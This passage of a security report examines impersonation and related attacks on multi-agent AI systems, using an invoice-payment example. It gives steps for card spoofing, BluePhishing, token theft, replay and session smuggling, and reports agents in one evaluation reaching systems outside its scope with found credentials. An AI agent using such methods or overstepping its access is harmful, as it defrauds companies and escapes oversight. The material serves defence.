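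The result does show that models are poor at telling a genuine card from a near-copy. A real attacker would change the address and add whatever else made the card more likely to be chosen. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because some of these changes are evidence of forgery only to a reader who knows the original, such as a version number of 1.0.1 when the current version is 1.0.0. A red team that repeats the test should count only the choices that lead to an address it controls, and compare their rate with the rate expected from random choice.

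### The other attacks on A2A systems

Card spoofing is one of six attacks in the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran the other five on a system based on the A2A project's own samples, in which a host agent coordinates three remote agents. All five reached a success rate of 100% in every field:

- **Capability cloaking.** An agent registers a harmless-looking card and conceals what else it does.
- **Half-open task flooding.** The attacker starts many tasks that wait for further input, never supplies it, and so uses up the system's capacity.
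- **Cycle overflow.** A request makes two agents refine each other's work until the system times out.
- **Agent-side request forgery.** A user gets a remote agent to fetch data from an internal address that the user could not reach.
- **Artifact-triggered script injection.** A malicious agent returns a document with code that can run in the user's browser.

Li and colleagues classify both card spoofing and capability cloaking as impersonation. Only card spoofing fits the definition used here, because a cloaked agent works under its own registered name but misrepresents its behaviour. The remaining four attacks do not depend on a false identity.

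With one cloaked agent in the system, the score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The 100% success rate means that the system never detected the cloaked agent, even though the published instructions required the agent to label its output as fabricated and to inflate every number at least a hundredfold. The most likely explanation is that nothing in the sample system checked what remote agents returned.

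The researchers also put a commercial-grade filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, in front of the system. It cut the success rate of request forgery to between 23% and 48%, but script injection still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They tested the filter only against the four attacks that don't involve discovery, so its effect on false cards is unknown.

### What the A2A specification leaves open

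A benchmark on sample code can't separate faults in the protocol from faults in the samples. Lotfi and colleagues instead analysed the text of version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification, without running any code. With help from language models, they turned the text into 929 formal statements, then into a map of an exchange's 37 possible states and the 76 transitions between them. They searched the map for missing checks.

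The researchers ran the search assuming that every party follows every rule and recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. The search produced 17 candidate weaknesses, of which 11 remained after an automated check and a manual review. Three of the researchers did the manual review themselves and rejected four candidates that had passed the automated check, because existing rules already prevented those attacks. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found, doesn't account for weaknesses missing from the search's candidates.

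Lotfi and colleagues label three of the 11 as spoofing. A fourth, which they label as tampering and information disclosure, comes close to impersonation.

- **Unattested skill claims.** An agent writes its own list of skills, and the protocol gives clients no means of checking it. A signature shows who published the card but not whether the claims are true. By itself this is misrepresentation under the agent's own name.
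- **A gap in the trust model for signing keys.** The paper lists this weakness without describing an attack. Elsewhere, Lotfi and colleagues advise clients not to trust a key address supplied by the card itself, since a forger could supply one too. If that is the gap, it permits impersonation directly.
- **Identity loss over several hops.** Each agent knows only the one that called it. When an agent at the end of a chain asks for a login, the request can reach the user looking as if it came from the first agent. The claimed and true senders differ, but the party deceived is a person.
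- **Cross-client context injection.** A client that knows the identifier of another client's conversation can add a task to it. The attacker logs in under its own name, so the first condition holds only if the remote agent then treats the added text as the other client's.

The other seven include updates that continue after a client loses access, permissions that grow during a task, and tasks that never end. A company that counted all 11 vulnerabilities as ways to impersonate an agent would considerably overestimate the impersonation problem.

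For skill claims, identity loss and context injection, the researchers built mathematical models that included A2A's existing protections. Each model allowed the attack until they added the missing check. This is good evidence that the specification does not rule the attacks out, but weaker evidence about products, because developers can add checks that are not in the specification. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) applied 11 security checks to each of five agent protocols, found 35 failures in the specifications and confirmed 12 of them in tests of implementations. The study counts a failure as a breach of the protocol only where the specification contains a mandatory rule, and classes the rest as gaps in recommendations or design.

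Lotfi and colleagues cite no position from the A2A maintainers on false Agent Cards. The researchers reported only the two findings they considered most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the project, which the Linux Foundation now hosts. The project's Technical Steering Committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. The paper does not quote the reply, so it is unclear whether the committee sees either finding as a flaw or something for developers to handle.

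Much of the danger in discovery arises because A2A allows a client to send a task to any agent whose card looks suitable, but a company can set stricter rules. Qiao and colleagues recommend either a standard format for cards, which would leave less room for persuasive wording, or an independent registry that vets its entries. In the invoice system, the company could let only two named engineers publish to the registry and have ordinary software compare the chosen card's address with an approved list before anything leaves the orchestrator. If the model chose a false card, this check would stop the task from reaching the fake agent.

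A company with only a few agents can also give them fixed addresses instead of using discovery. Li and colleagues could not run the card attack on LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, because its agents do not look for one another. Fixed addresses would suit the original four-agent invoice system well, but they would not stop an impostor that answers at the right address.

### Approval on a genuine page

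A list of approved agents offers little protection if a malicious agent can get approved. In November 2026, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a way to do this in Microsoft Entra, which many organisations use to manage accounts and access. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) concerns Entra Agent ID, an extension that gives AI agents their own identities. According to Compass Security (2026), these identities build on the records Entra already uses for ordinary applications, and Proofpoint argues that they can be abused in many of the same ways.

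Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. As Microsoft documents it, a blueprint has its own credentials and can do exactly one thing, which is to create or remove agent identities. A blueprint from one organisation can serve others, so a software supplier can offer the same agent to many customers. TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* and IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* give the steps of the attack:

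1. The attacker creates a blueprint in an Entra environment of their own, sets its credentials and the permissions it will request, and opens it to other organisations.
2. The attacker sends somebody at the target company a link to Microsoft's genuine approval page. To build the link, the attacker needs the company's Entra identifier and some details of an existing user.
3. The recipient approves the request. Entra then creates a local record of the blueprint inside the company's environment and automatically lets it create agent identities there.
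4. The attacker uses the blueprint's original credentials to create those identities, up to 250 for one blueprint, and obtains access tokens for them. The identities can inherit the permissions that the recipient approved.

Checking the web address before typing a password, the usual advice about phishing, doesn't help here because the address is correct and the attacker never needs the password. The attacker's access depends on who approves the request. TechRadar reports that only a suitably privileged administrator can grant permissions across the whole organisation, while ordinary users may be able to approve some narrower ones, depending on company policy. The scope of these permissions matters more than the limit of 250 identities, because even one identity may have access to every mailbox.

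Entra handles identity correctly throughout. The recipient approved the blueprint, the new identities belong to it, and Entra issued their tokens, so a system that checks those tokens will correctly accept them. The attacker lied to the recipient about the agent's purpose or maker, which Entra cannot check.

The approval alone is therefore not agent-to-agent impersonation, because the attacker has deceived a person and the agents hold valid identities. But it can make impersonation much easier. Suppose an administrator at the invoice company approves an agent that supposedly archives paid bills. The attacker then uses one of the new identities to contact the orchestrator, pose as the supplier-records agent and confirm a false account number. This works if the orchestrator accepts any identity in the company's Entra environment. The attack fails, despite the false agent's valid token, if the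 orchestrator accepts account confirmations only from the one identity on record for the supplier-records agent.

Proofpoint's work is a proof of concept, and IlSoftware.it notes that it does not describe an active criminal campaign. TechRadar's report contains no response from Microsoft, but Microsoft does document the automatic permission in the third step. It explains that a blueprint's local record receives this permission when an employee consents to a third-party agent, and that the record can also change and delete the identities it creates. It is unclear whether Microsoft intends to change this.

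Even a legitimate blueprint carries some of the same risk. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint gains access to all its agent identities in every organisation that uses it. An organisation that approves a blueprint therefore relies on the publisher's security for as long as the approval stands.

Entra permits all this, but a company can restrict it. Proofpoint recommends limiting who may approve third-party agents, granting the narrowest workable permissions, and setting rules that restrict when agent identities can log in. Entra's audit log records approvals and new identities. A malicious blueprint keeps the same identifier in every organisation that approves it, so one victim can share that identifier for others to search for.

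Reviewing permissions after approval is less dependable. Datadog Security Labs advises administrators to check the permissions of each blueprint and agent identity in Entra's admin centre. But IlSoftware.it reports that in Proofpoint's tests, some inherited permissions appeared neither there nor in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to query Entra. They were visible only in the access tokens while the agents were running, so a reviewer who relied on the admin centre could pass an agent with more access than its entry listed.

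## Stolen credentials, replayed messages and misused delegation

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A system can therefore check every token correctly and still carry out a thief's requests. It can also act on a signed message that an attacker resends, or on a request from a trusted agent that is following a stranger's instructions. None of these attacks causes a failed login, so a company that looks only for failed logins will miss them.

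### A stolen token

Suppose that the payment agent in the invoice system accepts orders from any process that presents the orchestrator's token. A theft could run like this:

1. The orchestrator attaches its token to each order, and a debugging log records its requests in full, token included.
2. An attacker who can read the log copies the token.
3. The attacker's script, running on another machine, sends the payment agent a new order for £18,000 with the copied token.
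4. The payment agent finds that the token is valid and belongs to the orchestrator, and pays.

This is impersonation, as is any use of a stolen token from another machine. The thief can write new orders until the token expires or the company withdraws it. A thief who stole the supplier-records agent's token could send false answers instead of false orders. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a leaked token to change the contact details that a lookup returns, which the agent then trusts.

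Common habits in agent systems make such thefts easier. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the usual practice as giving tools long-lived bearer tokens and delegating to sub-agents without narrowing their permissions. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in yesterday's log, but if a company replaces a key only once a year, a thief who copies it on a random day can use it for six months on average.

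A company may also run all its agents under one service account, a login meant for programs. An attacker then doesn't need to steal a credential, because the invoice agent, which routinely reads messages from strangers, already holds the one that the payment agent associates with the orchestrator. The log won't help identify which agent acted, because every agent's actions appear under the same account.

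Agents also keep secrets where a model can reveal them. A token that enters a model's input can remain in its conversation history or long-term memory, and hostile text may later get the model to pass it on. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) demonstrated such a theft on a team of web agents doing a shopping task. At the checkout, an error page told the agents to re-synchronise their session. One agent found a forum post with a false fix, which was to upload the session information. The agents summarised the instructions for one another until the upload looked like routine engineering work. The agent that performed the upload had downloaded the sensitive data itself, but had lost that context when it handed control back.

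A trial counted as a success if the uploaded file contained the exact live credential, so the experiment measured theft and not what a thief could do next. The researchers had made the session data available as a file, which they call a convenience, arguing that a real attacker could tell the agent to read and upload its own cookies.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested a stolen token in a small agent system they built, which passed one broad token unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. A replayed copy of the token worked, as it was certain to, because they had left out every protection that could have stopped it. Their review of existing frameworks is more informative. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three ties a token to the process that received it or limits a hijacked agent to its task. None is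 presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add these protections themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides them.

They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the broad token, compared with an average of 1.5 when its token covered only its own task. The size of that gap means little, since the researchers chose the size of the environment. But in a real company too, every tool added increases the damage from a broad token and not from a narrow one.

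### A payment approval sent twice

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not how many times it has been sent. Suppose the orchestrator signs an approval to pay the packaging supplier £18,000, and the payment agent checks the signature and pays. The next day, an attacker who recorded the message sends an identical copy, which doesn't require the orchestrator's key. The signature is still valid, so the payment agent pays the supplier another £18,000.

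The money goes to the supplier, so the attack appeals only to a dishonest supplier or somebody who controls its account. The exception is when an approval names the supplier only by reference and the payment agent looks up the account. This design is otherwise safer, but an attacker who has changed the account on file can replay an old approval and redirect the payment.

A replay is impersonation if the attacker sent the second copy, because both conditions hold: the message names the orchestrator but came from elsewhere, and the payment agent acted on the orchestrator's authority. If the orchestrator resent the message because it never received a reply, the sender is genuine and the case is an ordinary duplicate payment, even if the attacker blocked the reply on purpose. A one-time number in the approval, kept the same in any retry, would stop the second payment in all these cases. A red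 team that finds two payments still has to establish which process sent the second order before it records the result.

People's approvals have a similar weakness. *Loopjacking* (2026) describes attacks in which a person approves one action and the system applies the approval to a different one. In the invoice system, an attacker might change the account number after a clerk approves a £30,000 bill but before the payment goes out. A one-time number doesn't prevent this, because the system uses the approval only once. The approval must specify the amount and the account, and the payment agent must check both against the payment it is about to make. This is not agent-to-agent impersonation, because the attacker misuses the clerk's authority without posing as an agent.

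### The confused deputy

The six agencies' procurement example illustrated the confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that a similar pattern can arise when an agent retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards it to a more privileged agent.

Suppose a prompt injection has taken over the invoice agent. The invoice agent, using its own name, tells the supplier-records agent that the packaging supplier has changed banks and asks it to replace the account on file. The supplier-records agent makes the change with its own credential. The attacker's next doctored bill then passes the check, so the orchestrator orders the payment. Every message names its true sender, so the attack fails the first condition and is not impersonation. The supplier-records agent should have refused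 because the invoice agent was not authorized to request the change.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the problem as a condition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, u the user who makes a request, a the agent that carries it out, and t the resource it touches. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(u, t) ∉ R and (a, t) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers. The same condition describes the changed bank account if u is the invoice agent. The paper suggests checking the requester's permissions as well as the deputy's.

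That check would not catch every case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. If the user is the finance director, who is allowed to make payments, then (u, t) is in R and the formula detects no violation. The orchestrator has exceeded the task but not the director's permissions. To detect this, the payment tool would need access to the director's original request.

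*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates an attack in AIOS-AutoGen, a multi-agent framework. A trusted agent that controlled a smart lock ran alongside a third-party search agent. The search agent's hidden instructions made it broadcast messages that got the lock agent to perform privileged actions. A benign search agent could start the same attack if it retrieved a web page containing the instructions.

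In *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe but do not test a variant in which a compromised weather agent forges a storm warning and a logistics agent cancels flights because of it. They conclude that the security of the whole system depends on its weakest agent. That conclusion is too strong for the invoice system, where the supplier-records check can still stop a compromised invoice agent that cannot change the records.

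### Where the requester's identity is lost

The payment tool in the inbox example could identify only the agent that had called it. Longer chains have the same problem at every step. A2A ties identity to the connection between two agents. Lotfi and colleagues point out that its messages have no standard field for the person or agent that started the task. Suppose the invoice company pays overseas bills through an outside payments agent, which relies on a currency agent, which calls a bank.

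| Link | Whom the receiver can authenticate | Whom it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk to orchestrator | The clerk | Nobody is missing yet |
| 2. Orchestrator to outside payments agent | The orchestrator | The clerk |
| 3. Outside payments agent to currency agent | The outside payments agent | The clerk and the orchestrator |
| 4. Currency agent to bank | The currency agent | Everyone before it |

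The clerk's identity disappears at the second link, where the orchestrator logs in with its own credential. The orchestrator could write the clerk's name into the message, but that wouldn't prove to the outside payments agent that the request came from the clerk. By the fourth link, the bank can't distinguish a payment the clerk requested from one the outside payments agent invented.

No agent in the chain has used a false name, so the loss of identity is not impersonation. It can lead to a stolen credential, though, if the outside payments agent is malicious:

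1. The currency agent needs access to the company's bank account and returns a standard status that asks for authorisation.
2. The status travels back through the outside payments agent and the orchestrator to the clerk. It does not identify the agent that asked or the user it is acting for.
3. The clerk assumes that the orchestrator needs the access and obtains a credential from the bank, which knows no more about the chain than the clerk does.
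4. The credential travels down the chain. The outside payments agent forwards it and keeps a copy.

If the outside payments agent later presents its copy and the bank mistakes it for the currency agent, this resembles agent-to-agent impersonation, except that the bank's service is not an agent. The evidence for this attack is a mathematical model by Lotfi and colleagues, not a test on running agents. Dantuluri and Sundi find a similar gap in MCP, whose July 2026 authorisation rules do not record a chain of delegation between agents.

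### Which protocols are exposed

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists token theft and message replay as separate threats to all four protocols it covers: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). Because the entries are the same for every protocol, the list can't show which is safest.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) explains what would keep a stolen credential useful. It covers Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate the format of their own exchanges, but not ACP.

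| Protocol | Why a stolen or outdated credential may still work |
|---|---|
| MCP | Tokens rarely expire, and nothing forces a company to withdraw them after an update |
| A2A | The protocol sets no strict expiry for sensitive operations and requires no new login when an agent's capabilities change |
| ANP | A token for one layer of the protocol may work in another, and some credentials outlast an update |
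| Agora | Temporary privileges may outlast the negotiation that created them |

These judgements are based on the protocols' designs, not on incidents, and they are not entirely consistent. Anbiaee and colleagues write in one place that A2A tokens usually permit more than an agent needs, and in another that the tokens' limited scope contains the damage. The MCP entry also predates the July 2026 rules, which, according to Dantuluri and Sundi, provide for short-lived tokens and require each token to name the server it is for. Under those rules, a thief who steals a token for the payment server can't use it elsewhere, but could still use it on that server.

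Ferrag and colleagues also list credential theft by an intermediary, but they omit A2A from that entry. The attack can still happen over A2A, which is how the outside payments agent in the four-link chain steals credentials.

The evidence for replay is the thinnest. Dantuluri and Sundi replayed a token, but researchers seem so far to have only listed the reuse of a signed approval between agents as a threat, without testing it. A company that wants to know whether a replayed approval would make its payment agent pay twice will therefore have to test it. Sources also use the word "replay" differently. *Agentic AI Security* groups it with floods of requests that put a service out of action, while Kong and colleagues use it for messages that an attacker intercepts between two agents.

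### Agent session smuggling

An agent can also misuse a conversation it is legitimately part of. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A in 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the work on 3 November.

The attack depends on a session in which both agents remember earlier messages. The victim agent sends an ordinary request to a remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends questions or instructions of its own and adapts them to the victim's replies. It then returns the expected answer, which is normally all the user sees.

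In Unit 42's demonstration, a malicious remote research assistant targeted a financial assistant. The user asked for a briefing on AI market news, and the financial assistant delegated the task to the research assistant. In the first test, the research assistant asked apparently harmless clarifying questions. The financial assistant's replies disclosed the chat history, its instructions, and a list of its tools with their input formats. The log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer.

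In the second test, the research assistant sent extra requirements along with its work, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not ordered. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the victim had, either from public information or from an attack like the first. The write-up gives no success rate, so the two tests show only that the attack can work.

The research assistant's identity was genuine throughout. The financial assistant had chosen to contact it, and the smuggled messages came from the process they appeared to come from, so the attack doesn't meet the first condition for impersonation. The financial assistant was a confused deputy because it let an agent it had asked for news decide what it should do next. Signed Agent Cards would not have helped, as Unit 42 acknowledges, because an attacker can still subvert a trusted agent.

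Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* groups session smuggling with identity impersonation. One defence it recommends, rejecting mismatched identity claims, would have had no effect on Unit 42's session smuggling attack, because no claim in that attack was mismatched.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A and argues that the attack could work over any protocol that keeps conversation history. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, as in the original invoice system. It regards the attack as impossible over MCP, since MCP servers generally keep no history and don't use models. This holds for simple tools, but an agent behind an MCP connection may keep history and use a model.

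Unit 42 had not observed the technique in a real attack when it published, and no real case appears to have been reported since. This is weak evidence that attackers haven't used it, because most users can't see the exchange. In the invoice system, it would most likely occur over the link to an outside agent that checks overseas suppliers. That agent could ask which other bills are due this week, or request a small test payment before it confirms an account.

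Unit 42 considers the most effective defence to be having a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. *Loopjacking* points out that a smuggled instruction could supply a changed action, and a system could then apply an earlier approval to it. The clerk who approves a £1 test payment must therefore see the account number it will go to, and the payment agent must refuse to pay any other account.

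## How agents prove who they are, and what each proof leaves open

After a year of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft advises companies to verify an agent's identity "cryptographically, not positionally". For high-risk uses, it recommends that a company issue each agent a credential at setup, attach a verifiable identity to every message between agents, and reject any role that a sender merely claims. Paying bills is surely a high-risk use.

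Cryptographic identity usually depends on a pair of keys. An agent signs data with a private key that it never discloses. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The company still has to know which agent the private key belongs to and stop anyone else from using it.

### Connections, cards, messages and tokens

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate, in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a name. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. Each side also checks the certificate's issuer, name and expiry date. This identifies the program at the other end.

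The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents. It lets two agents verify each other's identity while they are connected, but it leaves no signature on the payment order for an auditor to check afterwards. It therefore doesn't ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a sender can't later deny what it sent, although the agencies say it does. TLS also covers only one connection. If the orchestrator posts its orders in a shared channel, the payment agent can verify that it has reached the genuine channel, but not who posted the order.

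SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs and automatically issuing them certificates. A local service inspects a running program, for instance by looking up its account and software image through the operating system, and issues a short-lived certificate in the matching name. The program therefore needs no stored password to get its first credential. But copies of a program often share a name, so the certificate may not show which copy acted.

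To sign an Agent Card, the publisher converts it into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs the result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client repeats the conversion, fetches the public key identified in the signature, and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it. An attacker can still copy the whole card, but can't replace the address in it without invalidating the signature. Somebody must also choose which keys the client trusts, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the software vendor API7, leaves that choice to whoever runs the client.

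A signed message carries its own proof, so it works through a shared channel. The sender signs the whole order together with a one-time number and the time. The receiver checks the signature, confirms that the number is new and rejects old orders. The receiver then knows that the key's holder recently approved this exact order, and that it hasn't already acted on the order.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a key. With each request, the holder signs a proof that gives the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server checks that the proof's key matches the one named in the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it would still be valid if a compromised intermediary changed the account number in an order.

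*Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes how OpenAI's agents found working credentials for the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared access information with one another and got into systems outside the evaluation. If the credentials had been tokens tied to a private key, the agents would have needed that key to use them.

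Token exchange records whom an agent is acting for. OAuth is the usual standard for granting programs limited access, and its extension RFC 8693 lets an agent present the user's token and its own to a token service. The service checks whether this agent may act for this user. If so, it issues a new token, ideally with narrower permissions. If the clerk is the user and the orchestrator is the agent, the new token gives the receiver both names.

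RFC 8693 allows a token that names only the user, which makes the agent indistinguishable from that user. The standard calls this impersonation. When several agents exchange tokens in turn, the token can list them all, but the standard tells receivers to base access decisions only on the user and the latest agent. The earlier names help an investigator but don't restrict access. A token from an exchange also remains a bearer token unless the company adds DPoP or something similar.

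### What A2A and MCP require

Google's 2025 version of the A2A specification requires a server to authenticate every request by the method its Agent Card declares. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists login methods among the card's optional fields, so a server whose card declares none apparently has nothing to check.

MCP's 2025 specification makes authorisation optional, but sets firm rules for remote servers that use it. The MCP column in the table below combines that specification with Dantuluri and Sundi's account of the July 2026 rules.

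| Control | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Caller logs in | Required on every request, by the declared method | Optional; on every request if a remote server uses it |
| Signed self-description | Optional | No Agent Card |
| Signed messages with a one-time number | Not defined | Not defined |
| Token names the server it is for | Depends on the login method | Required where authorisation is in use |
| Token tied to its holder's key | Depends on the login method | Not required |
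| Record of the user and every agent in the chain | No standard field | None |

A company can therefore follow both protocols to the letter and still have no proof of who wrote a particular payment order.

### One payment order, checked in full

Suppose that the orchestrator orders the £18,000 payment to the packaging supplier. The order names the orchestrator as sender and the payment agent as recipient. It gives the supplier, the account and the amount, along with a random number and the time, and the orchestrator signs all of it. Ordinary software then runs five checks before the payment agent's model sees anything:

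1. **Verify the signature.** The software tests the signature against the order and the public key that the order names. Without this check, the reporting script could again type the orchestrator's name, and anyone who relayed a genuine order could change the account number.
2. **Match the key to a registered agent.** The software looks the key up in the company's own list and confirms that it belongs to the orchestrator. Without this check, an attacker could create a new pair of keys and sign an order in the orchestrator's name. The signature would be perfectly valid.
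3. **Reject a used number.** The software compares the number with those of earlier orders and refuses any order that is too old. Without this check, an attacker could resend yesterday's order and the supplier would get another £18,000.
4. **Check the intended recipient.** The order must name this payment agent. If the company also runs a trial copy that moves no money, an attacker could otherwise take an order signed for the trial copy and send it to the live agent, which has never seen the number.
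5. **Check permission for this action.** The orchestrator must be allowed to order a payment of this size to this supplier. Without this check, a hijacked invoice agent could sign a payment order under its own name and the payment agent would pay.

As a condition, let the order be m = (s, r, a, n, t), with sender s, recipient r, action a, number n and time t. Let k be the public key and σ the signature. The payment agent p should act only if

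verify(k, m, σ) = 1, owner(k) = s, n ∉ N, |T − t| ≤ Δ, r = p and (s, a) ∈ P

where N is the set of used numbers, T the current time, Δ the greatest age allowed and P the set of permitted pairs of sender and action. The time limit keeps N small. If the software refuses anything more than five minutes old, it can forget a number once the order that carried it has expired.

For the third check, the software must check an order's number and record it in a single step, or two copies that arrive together may both pass before it records the number. It should also record a number only after verifying the signature. Otherwise an attacker who sees an order on its way could send a forged copy first, use up the number and block the genuine payment.

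Permissions must also be current. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has authority to spend $20,000 and negotiates for several days. Its owner then notices a mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit, even though every identity in the deal is genuine.

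All five checks would also pass if an impostor had posed as the supplier-records agent and confirmed a false account, because the orchestrator's order would be genuine. To catch this, the supplier-records agent can sign its confirmation and the orchestrator can attach it to the order. The payment agent then verifies both signatures. The confirmation has to name the bill and the account, or an attacker could attach an old confirmation to a new order.

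### Which control stops which attack

The ratings below are based on how each control works, not on tests. They apply to a company that uses one control at a time, keeps a reliable list of which key belongs to which agent, and has ordinary software do the checking.

| Attack | Mutual TLS with SPIFFE | Signed Agent Card | Signed message with one-time number | DPoP token | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
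| A script types another agent's name | Limits | Does not address | Stops | Limits | Limits |
| A false process answers at an agent's position | Stops | Does not address | Stops | Does not address | Does not address |
| A copied Agent Card gives a new address | Stops | Stops | Limits | Does not address | Does not address |
| A thief presents a stolen token | Stops | Does not address | Stops | Stops | Limits |
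| An attacker resends an approval | Limits | Does not address | Stops | Limits | Does not address |
| A thief copies an agent's private key | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| A confused deputy acts for someone without permission | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits |
| A hijacked agent reports a false amount | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |

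Several of the "limits" ratings depend on the route a message takes. Mutual TLS and tokens reveal that a typed name is false if the script connects to the payment agent directly, but not if the order arrives through a shared channel. A signature check would reject a reply from an impostor using a copied Agent Card, but only after the orchestrator had sent the impostor the supplier's bank details. SPIFFE helps against a stolen private key only because its certificates soon expire.

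Signed messages stop four of the six forms of impersonation in the table, more than any other control. They are the only control that neither A2A nor MCP defines, so the invoice company would have to design its own format and write its own checks.

### Compromised agents with valid identities

None of these controls detects a prompt injection, which leaves the agent's keys unchanged. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That check would detect a replaced program, but a hijacked invoice agent would pass because its code hasn't changed. An outside agent may also be dishonest without being compromised, and it can validly sign false statements.

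Trust in an agent can also go out of date. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for when an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust stays the same. For example, a payment agent with a new model and new tools may still have the same name and permissions as last year.

Monitoring can catch some of what identity checks miss. The six agencies recommend independent monitors that compare agents' reports with system logs, and regular audits of identity and privilege changes for signs of impersonation. They also advise companies to keep agents from writing to the logs. In the invoice system, a program could check every hour that each payment on the bank's list matches an order in the orchestrator's own log. A payment without a matching order would suggest that somebody else was using the orchestrator's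 key. The check would come too late to stop that payment, but it would limit the loss to about an hour's payments. Monitors that look for unusual behaviour are less dependable here, because a thief can order ordinary-sized payments to ordinary-looking accounts.

Human approval adds a judgement about whether an action makes sense, but it is easier to bypass than it looks. Microsoft's red team exploited this weakness more consistently than any other over the year. The team wore reviewers down with requests, exploited systems in which the model decided whether to ask for approval, and split actions into steps that each seemed too small to review. Splitting would work against the invoice company's £25,000 threshold, since two bills for £18,000 would avoid the review that one bill for £36,000 would get.

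Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to determine when to ask for approval, and showing the actual tool call on the approval screen rather than the agent's account of it. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how many approvals one reviewer handles, and having the system slow down or pause less important agents when requests exceed that limit. The invoice company could also require approval whenever a supplier's account number changes, whatever the amount. That would catch the fraud an attacker most wants to commit, and these changes should be rare enough for a clerk to read each request properly.

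The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, an agent shouldn't be able to pay £18,000 without a person's approval, however well it proves its identity.

### Controls for different settings

Which of these controls a company can apply depends on who runs the other agents. This is the main argument of a report that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. The Australian AI Safety Institute released it in August 2026, according to Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*. The report divides deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

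In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent, as in the original invoice system. It can trust an agent because it knows where the agent came from. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identity tied to a named person who answers for it. Agents shouldn't share credentials or borrow an employee's. Each delegation should pass on less authority than the delegating agent has, and each agent should recheck permission at every privileged action. They argue that mature standards already provide the technology for linking agents to accountable people.

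In the second tier, several organisations accept common rules. For example, the invoice company might work with an outside agent that checks overseas suppliers, but it can't inspect that agent or read its logs. The participants therefore need a shared identity system, so that each can verify whom an agent works for, and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions, which commits it to that account but doesn't prove that the actions happened. The participants also have to agree on what their terms mean, because two correctly identified agents may understand "authorise payment" differently.

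The third tier is the open internet, where no common rules apply and a company may not know who is behind an agent, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any agent they encounter there may be hostile. Solomon's summary adds that a company should limit what its own agent can reach inside the company.

The report is slightly inconsistent about how a company moves between tiers. It describes the move as the company's own choice in one place, but elsewhere warns that a system can leave the first tier when a supplier or customer starts using an agent. The warning is more useful in practice. If the packaging supplier replaces its billing clerk with an agent, the invoice company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern, and it may not have noticed.

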